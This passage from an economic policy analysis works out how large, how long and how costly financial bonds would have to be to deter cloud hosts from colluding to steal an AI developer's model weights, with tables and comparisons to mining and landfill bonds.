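If a developer releases a new flagship model every six months, hosts must post new bonds while the bonds for old models are still locked. Suppose each host keeps each model for six months and the bond stays locked for five years after that. Each bond is then in place for five and a half years, and by the end of that time each host has 11 outstanding. At $8.1 billion per bond, that is $89 billion per host and $445 billion for all five hosts.

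A single $8.1 billion bond from each host, covering all the models, would be much cheaper, but it would not deter a second theft. With three hosts, $24.3 billion is at stake. The chance of proof within five years is 0.5 × 82%, or 41%, so selling one model brings in $10 billion and adds about $10 billion to the hosts' expected loss. If they have already sold one model in secret, selling another raises their chance of losing the bonds from 41% to 65%, assuming that the two sales come to light independently. The second sale therefore adds $5.9 billion to their expected loss and $10 billion to their gain.

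Lin and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that every leak is public and is the coalition's last. When leaks can stay secret, a pooled bond must be large enough to deter the sale of every model it covers. For m models of equal value, with independent chances of proof p, each host must post

m × V/(k × (1 − (1 − p)^m)).

| Models covered | Separate bonds per host | One pooled bond per host |
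|---|---|---|
| 1 | $8.1 billion | $8.1 billion |
| 2 | $16.2 billion | $10.2 billion |
| 3 | $24.3 billion | $12.6 billion |
| 5 | $40.5 billion | $17.9 billion |
| 11 | $89.1 billion | $36.8 billion |

The pooled bond is smaller because the hosts lose all of it if the developer proves any one sale. It must stay locked for five years after the host returns its last share. The figure for 11 models is somewhat conservative because it assumes the coalition sells all 11 before anyone proves the first sale.

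Pooling saves nothing if the sales would all be discovered together or not at all, which could happen if the coalition sold all the models to one well-guarded buyer.

A small update does not need a full new bond. Suppose a buyer that already has the old version would pay $1 billion for the new one, and a buyer that has neither would pay $11 billion. Then V has risen by $1 billion, and each host adds $0.8 billion to its bond.

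### Who should receive the interest

A bond locked for years earns substantial interest. At an assumed 4% a year, $8.1 billion grows to $9.9 billion in five years. An honest host should receive this interest when the bond is released. Until then it should stay in escrow, and a host that forfeits the bond should forfeit the interest too.

A penalty deters less the later it comes. If a host could earn 10% a year on its money elsewhere, losing $1 of its bond four years from now is like losing 68 cents today. If the bond earns 4% interest a year and the host loses that too, the figure is 80 cents. Paying out the interest every year would let a guilty host keep it.

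A developer that received the interest on the bond would have a reason to extend the lock-up and to delay deciding whether to file a claim. Hosts would also charge more to make up for the lost income. Even if the host receives the interest, the bond costs it money whenever it could have earned a higher return elsewhere.

### Guarantees for mines and landfills

Regulators already require companies to guarantee obligations that last for years after the profitable work ends. A 1977 US law requires coal companies to post a bond before starting a surface mine. The regulator can release 60% once the company has refilled and regraded the land. The last part must stay in place for at least five years after the final planting, or ten in dry regions, in case the vegetation dies.

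A developer could also release a host's bond in stages, but the first deposit would have to be larger. If the developer returned 60% after two years and the rest after five, the bond would have to start at $10.6 billion in the middle case instead of $8.1 billion, and would fall to $4.2 billion after two years. On the assumed curve, half of the eventual proof arrives in the first two years, while the whole bond is in place, and another 32% arrives in the next three, when only 40% of the bond is left.

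A mining company can get its bond back by restoring the land, because an inspector can see whether the work was done. Hazardous-waste landfills are a closer comparison, since a leak can go unseen underground. US rules generally require landfill owners to monitor a closed site for 30 years and to show that they can pay for the monitoring. Wells can detect contamination at a landfill, but no test can show that three hosts never combined their shares of the weights, so an honest host cannot get its bond back early by passing an inspection.

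Mining also shows the danger of relying on a promise for such a long time. The 1977 law lets regulators accept a financially strong company's own guarantee in place of collateral. Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody, three of the largest US coal companies, all used this option and filed for bankruptcy in 2015 or 2016.

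## What holding the bond costs

A coal company that guarantees its own obligations ties up no money, so the largest ones preferred to do this until they went bankrupt. A host that sets money aside gives up what that money could have earned elsewhere. For the middle test value of $10 billion, the five hosts need $33.3 billion of bonds, and the five-year lock-up raises this to $40.5 billion. If the hosts need to earn six percentage points more than the locked money yields, the bonds cost them $2.4 billion a year. The actual gap is below one point for the largest clouds and about ten points for CoreWeave.

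### Six ways to post a bond

The host's own money is at stake whether it posts cash or US government securities. Cash in escrow earns roughly the short-term interest rate. The Federal Reserve kept its target for that rate at 3.75% to 4% in late October, according to Xinhua's *U.S. Fed holds interest rate steady ahead of midterm elections* (2026). Government securities pay more. On December 4, two-year notes yielded 4.83% and ten-year notes yielded 5.05%, according to 方's *美國11月就業爆冷減少6千人 公債殖利率週五全面走低* (2026). Longer notes are riskier as collateral, because a one-percentage-point rise in yields cuts the price of a ten-year note by nearly 8% and that of a two-year note by only about 2%.

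With a letter of credit, a bank promises to pay as soon as the arbiter presents a ruling, then collects the money from the host. The bank's fee is usually close to the margin it would charge the host on a loan. Insider Monkey's *CoreWeave Pays SOFR +5.5%. Nebius Pays +2.5%* gives those margins for two smaller AI clouds over SOFR, the usual US benchmark for floating-rate loans. On a bond of $8.1 billion, one host's part of the total, CoreWeave would pay about $445 million a year and Nebius $202 million. Banks typically issue these letters for a year at a time, so the contract should let the arbiter draw the full amount into escrow if the bank declines to renew. A US national bank can generally lend no more than 15% of its capital to one borrower without good collateral, so such a bank would need $54 billion of capital to issue the letter alone.

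A surety, usually an insurance company, also promises to pay if the host breaks its obligations. Sureties commonly charge 0.5% to 3% of the guaranteed amount a year, or $40 million to $243 million here. Unlike a bank, a surety normally investigates a claim before paying and can raise the host's defenses against it. A parent company's guarantee has no separate price, but it sets no money aside. EigenCloud's services pay fees equal to about 0.05% of its deposits a year, which makes restaked tokens look cheapest, but no sensible depositor would accept that rate for a serious risk of losing the deposit.

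| Form of bond | Yield or price per year | Who pays first | What a guilty host loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash in escrow | earns about 4% | host | the whole bond |
| US government notes | earn about 5% | host | the whole bond |
| Letter of credit | costs 2.5% to 5.5% for smaller AI clouds | bank | whatever the bank can collect |
| Surety bond | commonly costs 0.5% to 3% | surety | whatever the surety can collect |
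| Parent guarantee | no separate price | parent | up to the parent's wealth |
| Restaked tokens | cost about 0.05% at present fees | depositors | only the stake it owns |

### When the surety cannot collect

A surety can charge so little because it expects to get its money back. The host signs an agreement to repay anything the surety pays out, so a surety bond deters a rich host about as well as cash does. It does much less to deter a host that could not repay.

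Suppose three hosts each have a surety bond of $8.1 billion, and the sureties could recover only $1 billion from each host. The hosts sell the weights for $10 billion. The chance of proof within five years is 41%, so together they expect to lose 0.41 × $3 billion, or $1.2 billion, and come out $8.8 billion ahead. If the developer proves its case, it receives $24.3 billion, which may fully compensate it. But the bonds did not deter the theft, because only the coalition's own loss counts in Lin and colleagues' condition. As with restaked tokens, the required bond rises as the host's share of the loss shrinks. A surety that expects to recover half of the bond from the host would have to guarantee $16.2 billion per host.

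The surety has its own reason to keep the host honest. *Environmental Risks and Bank Liability* models a similar case, in which a bank must pay for environmental damage caused by a company it lends to. If the bank knows everything the company does, full liability leads to the right amount of care. If the company can hide what kind of risk it poses, full liability makes the bank lend too little. Partial liability then works better, though it may still fall short of the best achievable result.

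Because a surety would know very little about a secret sale of weights, it would probably turn away small hosts or demand cash collateral for the full amount. Full collateral restores the deterrent, but the host then has to find $8.1 billion and pay the premium.

### The yearly cost

The cost of a bond that the host funds itself is

bond × (return the host requires − return the bond earns).

For the middle case, the annual cost is $40.5 billion × 6%, or $2.4 billion, which comes to $12.1 billion over five years. The five-year lock-up begins only when a host returns its share, so six months of hosting beforehand raises the total to $13.4 billion. Much of the cost comes late, which lowers its present value. If the hosts require an 11% return and the bond earns 5%, the present value of the five-year cost is $40.5 billion × (1 − (1.05/1.11)⁵), or $9.8 billion.

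Whether six points is the right gap depends on what the host would otherwise do with the money. A host loses six points if it funds its bond by canceling a data center that would have earned 11%. But part of that higher return is compensation for risk, since a data center is a much riskier investment than government notes. A host that can borrow the money and still build the data center loses only the difference between its borrowing rate and the yield on the notes.

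For the largest hosts, that difference is small. CFi.CN's *科技巨头万亿发债推AI基建 信用市场风险与机遇并存* (2026) reports that companies with good credit ratings pay about 0.7 percentage points more to borrow than the US government. It also reports that Amazon has sold about $63 billion of debt this year, Alphabet $45 billion and Oracle $25 billion. Another $8.1 billion would increase this year's borrowing by 13% for Amazon, 18% for Alphabet and 32% for Oracle. Oracle already pays more to borrow than it used to because investors have become wary of its debt.

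Companies with weaker credit pay much more to borrow. EconoTimes' *CoreWeave’s High-Yield Bond Yield Reaches 15% as Borrowing Costs Rise* (2026) gives an average yield of 8.41% for their debt in mid-October, the highest in 18 months. The next table assumes the locked notes earn 5%.

| Host's borrowing terms | Gap | One host, per year | Five such hosts, per year | Five hosts, five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
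| Average for good credit | 0.7 points | $57 million | $0.28 billion | $1.4 billion |
| Nebius loan | 2.5 points | $202 million | $1.0 billion | $5.1 billion |
| Average for weak credit | 3.4 points | $275 million | $1.4 billion | $6.9 billion |
| Assumed gap | 6 points | $486 million | $2.4 billion | $12.1 billion |
| CoreWeave unsecured debt | 10 points | $810 million | $4.0 billion | $20.2 billion |

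The gap can change quickly. Borrowing for a data center built for CoreWeave cost 7% in June 2026, down from 10% the previous November (Stan, 2026, *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months*). By September, the owners of another CoreWeave data center had to pay 9.25%, about 2.7 points more than similarly rated borrowers, according to Wallstreetcn. The rating agency S&P cited reliance on a single tenant with weak credit as a key risk. The yield on CoreWeave's own bonds rose from 9.675% at issue in June to about 15% in October (EconoTimes, 2026, *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny*). At the October yield, borrowing $8.1 billion would cost CoreWeave about $431 million more a year than at the June rate.

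CoreWeave can borrow more cheaply against collateral. In December it raised $4.35 billion for six years at three percentage points over the benchmark, and investors offered more than $10 billion, according to 金融界's *认购订单超100亿美元！CoreWeave(CRWV.US)完成43.5亿美元贷款，凭Meta合同与AI芯片担保获投资级定价* (2026). The collateral is AI chips that CoreWeave installed to serve Meta. Lenders could not seize a bond in the same way, because the arbiter has the first claim on it.

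Lenders could accept a claim on whatever the arbiter returns. If the host is honest, that is the whole bond with interest, so the loan might cost far less than 15%. But if lenders can collect only from the returned bond, they bear the entire loss after a forfeiture, and the host has nothing to lose. If they can also pursue the host, the deterrent is limited to what the host's owners have invested. A financially weak host can therefore lower the cost of its bond mainly by shifting the risk to someone else, which defeats the bond's purpose.

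Such unequal borrowing costs change how a developer should divide the bonds. Suppose three strong hosts have a gap of 0.7 points and two weak hosts have a gap of ten. Equal bonds cost the five hosts $1.8 billion a year, and the two weak hosts bear nine-tenths of it. If the weak hosts instead post nothing and the strong ones post $24.3 billion each, the total posted rises from $40.5 billion to $72.9 billion, but the yearly cost falls to $0.5 billion. Any three hosts still include at least one strong host, whose bond alone deters the sale. Lin and colleagues' linear program minimizes the total amount posted, so a developer should first multiply each host's bond in that total by the host's gap, which makes the program minimize the yearly cost.

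This works only if at most two hosts are weak, since three hosts without bonds could rebuild the model together. It also requires Microsoft, Alphabet or Amazon to lock up about a quarter of the cash it reported in September 2025. Borrowing on that scale might widen the 0.7-point gap.

### Who would pay

The earlier estimates of yearly profit from Anthropic's minimum payments were $6.0 billion for Google, $4.3 billion for Amazon and $2.6 billion for Microsoft. At a six-point gap, holding one bond would cost Google 8% of that profit, Amazon 11% and Microsoft 19%. At a 0.7-point gap, it would cost each company between 1% and 2%.

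CoreWeave could not afford the bond. It earned $207 million from operations in the third quarter of 2026 and paid $846 million in interest, according to *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (Dina, 2026). At a ten-point gap, the bond would cost it another $202 million a quarter. CoreWeave's finance chief has said the parent company does not intend to issue more unsecured debt through 2027 at current yields.

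Hosts would try to recover the cost through higher prices, and they would probably succeed while computing capacity is scarce. Anthropic's computing cost $9.9 billion in the third quarter, or $39.6 billion at a yearly rate. A surcharge of $2.4 billion would add 6% to that bill, and one of $0.28 billion would add 0.7%.

A single bond is less affordable than these percentages suggest, because it stays in place after the developer stops selling the model. At a six-point gap, the bond costs $12.1 billion over five years, well above the $7.5 billion that a flagship model would earn its developer over its sales life. At a 0.7-point gap, it costs $1.4 billion, or 19% of those earnings.

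A developer that releases a flagship every six months needs coverage for 11 models at once. Pooled bonds for all 11 total $184 billion. Holding them would cost $1.3 billion a year at 0.7 percentage points, or $11 billion at six points, which is more than a quarter of Anthropic's computing bill.

Anthropic could instead provide the money, since Nolan reports that it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. If it lent each host $8.1 billion at 5%, the interest on the notes would cover the interest on the loan, and Anthropic would bear the opportunity cost. The host would still have to owe the loan after forfeiting the bond, because otherwise it would lose nothing by stealing. If the host could not repay, the loan would have the same weakness as a surety bond.

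Customers already finance some hosts. CoreWeave expects about $9 billion in prepayments and deposits within three months, according to Dina. If a developer paid part of its prepayment into escrow until the end of the lock-up, a host that stole the weights would lose money it had earned. This would deter theft without new borrowing, but a host that needs the prepayment to buy chips cannot leave it in escrow for five years.

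### Leaks that the host did not choose

A bond changes what is profitable for a company, but the thief may be an employee or an outsider who pays nothing when the company forfeits the bond. Linwei Ding's theft from Google, which involved no model weights, shows that an employee can act against a company's interests for a long time without its knowledge, but it is not evidence that companies would collude.

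Secret sharing already protects well against one dishonest employee, who can usually reach only one host's share. Suppose each of the five hosts has a 2% chance each year of losing its share to an employee or intruder. If the losses were independent, the chance of three or more in a year would be about 10 × 0.02³, or 0.008%. The real chance is higher because hosts often run the same software, and one flaw could let an intruder into several of them. A contractor who works for several hosts could also reach more than one share.

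The contract has to specify what happens to the bonds after such a leak. It can make a host forfeit its bond whenever anyone uses that host's share to rebuild the model, or only if the developer proves that the host's management took part. Both rules are narrower than collective forfeiture, under which all five hosts forfeit their bonds after any leak.

Making the host forfeit its bond after any leak leads it to invest in protection, as in Shavell's model. With an $8.1 billion bond at stake, the host should be willing to spend up to $81 million a year to reduce the annual chance of a leak by one percentage point. If forfeiture required proof of management's guilt, a careless host would keep its bond, and only its reputation and other contract terms would give it a reason to protect the weights.

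The disadvantage is that a host can lose its bond without having done anything wrong. If the chance of this is 1% a year, an $8.1 billion bond costs each host an average of $81 million a year, and the five hosts together $405 million. This adds one percentage point to the gap, so the total yearly cost rises from $2.4 billion to $2.8 billion if the gap was six points, and from $0.28 billion to $0.69 billion if it was 0.7 points. For a large cloud, the risk of losing the bond unfairly could therefore cost more than financing it.

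Innocent losses also weaken the deterrent, because a host that may lose its bond anyway has less to lose by stealing. Let f be the chance that an honest host forfeits its bond during the lock-up. If this risk is independent of the chance of proof after a theft, the required bond becomes

B = V/(kp(1 − f)).

A 1% yearly risk makes f about 4.9% over five years, so the bond rises from $8.1 billion to $8.5 billion.

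An arbiter's mistakes would cause some of these losses, and those mistakes matter most if the scheme works. Suppose the bonds deter nearly all collusion, so that a theft occurs in only 0.1% of years, and the developer proves 41% of those thefts. If the arbiter also wrongly finds hosts guilty in 1% of years, about 96% of all guilty findings are mistaken. Hosts would be right to refuse a bond on those terms. For even half of the findings to be correct, the arbiter could make no more than about one such mistake every 2,400 years.

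Requiring proof of guilt before forfeiture protects innocent hosts but lets guilty ones disguise a sale as a break-in. Three hosts that want to sell the weights can leave a server unpatched and let the buyer break in. If this halves the chance of proof, the bond must double from B to 2B, which costs a host an extra B × g a year, where g is its gap. Forfeiture for any leak avoids the doubling but costs the host an expected B × f₁ a year, where f₁ is the yearly chance of an innocent loss, so it is cheaper if f₁ is smaller than g. A large cloud with a gap of 0.7 points should accept forfeiture for any leak only if its yearly risk is below 0.7%, while a host with a six-point gap should accept it up to a risk of 6%.

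A contract could also set a smaller penalty for carelessness. For example, a host might forfeit 5% of its bond, or about $400 million, if it failed to follow agreed security procedures, and the whole bond only if its management took part in a theft. An honest host that followed the procedures would lose nothing, but a host that staged a break-in would lose at least the 5%. That is too little to deter a $10 billion sale, so the developer would still need to be able to expose staged break-ins.

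### Secret government orders

A government can order hosts to hand over their shares and forbid them to tell the developer. China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organizations to assist state intelligence work and keep it secret, and some US surveillance orders also forbid recipients to disclose them. The bond does not deter the government, because the government does not forfeit it.

The bond could still give the host a reason to resist. When Yahoo challenged a US surveillance order in 2008, the government threatened it with a fine of $250,000 a day. At that rate, the fine would take 89 years to reach $8.1 billion. But a court can increase a fine, and a government can imprison executives or close a business. A court in the same country might also refuse to enforce a contract that penalizes a company for obeying the law.

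Exempting hosts that acted under a government order creates a loophole. Three guilty hosts could claim they had received an order they were not allowed to show anyone, and a friendly government might confirm their claim.

A developer can protect itself better by choosing hosts so that no government has power over three of them. Five hosts would have to come from at least three countries. That rules out using Microsoft, Google and Amazon together if the US government is the concern. For an American developer, this would mainly protect against foreign governments, because the US government could order the developer itself to hand over its complete copy. A global cloud company may have to obey several foreign governments, so knowing where it is headquartered is not enough to tell which ones have power over it.

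### Why employers rarely ask for bonds

Economists have proposed bonds to deter other hidden misconduct, particularly by workers who might neglect their jobs and companies that might pollute. *Limits to Environmental Bonds* (Shogren, Herriges and Govindasamy 1991; published in *Ecological Economics* in 1993) compares the two. Other researchers were then recommending that companies post a bond before starting activities with uncertain environmental effects. Shogren and colleagues observed that few people had examined the limits of this idea, although labor economists had studied them in detail for workers. The three limits they identify are moral hazard, lack of ready money and legal restrictions. Their main example is farm pollution from many fields at once, where it is hard to tell who caused the damage, as it is with a leak when several hosts hold the weights.

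Moral hazard, a lack of ready money and legal restrictions all apply to hosts. Moral hazard means that someone can profit from conduct that others cannot observe. It affects the holder of a bond as well as the person who posts it, since whoever keeps forfeited money has a reason to make false accusations. Destroying the forfeited money, or giving it to a third party, removes this motive but leaves the developer without compensation. CoreWeave is an example of a host that lacks ready money, and the law is restrictive because courts disfavor disproportionate penalties.

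Lin (2004) reviews two related explanations for why employers rarely require bonds. The necessary amount can exceed what a worker owns, and a worker may not get the money back if the employer goes bankrupt, which is more likely for some employers than others. A host would have the same worry about bankruptcy if it lent billions to an AI developer, so an independent escrow agent should hold the bond.

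Shogren and colleagues also consider four alternatives from labor economics. Two resemble methods discussed earlier: paying hosts more than the market price, and paying them more in later years if they stay honest. The others are a trust fund and a tournament, in which workers compete for a prize and the employer only has to rank them. A developer could run such a tournament by promising its next contract to the hosts with the best security audits. This would reward careful hosts and cost little, but three hosts that secretly combined their shares could still score well in an audit.

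Large bonds also limit who can take part. *Can environmental bonds manage policy-induced risks?* (Smith, 2022) makes this point about large, long-lasting environmental bonds. It suggests using futures markets, where people trade contracts on later outcomes, to reduce the cost of the locked money and share the risk. But a market that paid out when a model's weights leaked would let hosts secretly insure themselves or even profit from their own theft. Without such a market, the bond would exclude smaller hosts and leave a few giant companies that already do business with one another. A developer would then have better-funded bonds but fewer independent hosts to choose from.

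### Spending the money on security

At an assumed $500,000 per person, $2.4 billion a year would employ about 4,900 security staff, nearly five times as many people as RAND assigns to a top-priority state operation. This spending could also protect the developer's own copy of the weights, which no host's bond covers. Security measures directly address employees and intruders, who are more common threats than a conspiracy of three hosts. However, extra guards and software cannot fully protect weights from the hosts the bond is meant to deter, because those hosts own the machines and control the buildings.

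A bond pays for itself if it reduces a developer's expected losses from leaks by at least as much as it costs. At the six-point gap, the bond costs $2.4 billion a year. If a leak would cost $7.5 billion, the earnings of one flagship, the bond has to reduce the yearly chance of a leak by 32 percentage points, or by 3.8 points at a 0.7-point gap. If a leak would cost $50 billion, the required reductions are 4.9 points at the six-point gap and 0.6 points at the 0.7-point gap. It is hard to believe that the chance of three large cloud companies conspiring to steal a model is anywhere near 5% a year. For a developer that considers only its own losses, a bond at the six-point gap is probably a worse use of money than security. A government worried about a rival obtaining the weights might count a much larger loss and reach a different conclusion.

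Some security spending makes the bond cheaper. If better logs, investigators and rewards for informers raised the chance of eventual proof from 50% to 60%, the total bond would fall from $40.5 billion to $33.7 billion. At a six-point gap, this would save $405 million a year, and shortening the median time to proof from two years to one would save $365 million a year. At a gap of 0.7 points, the same improvements would save only $47 million and $43 million a year, so the developer would have to justify most of their cost by the thefts they prevent or expose.
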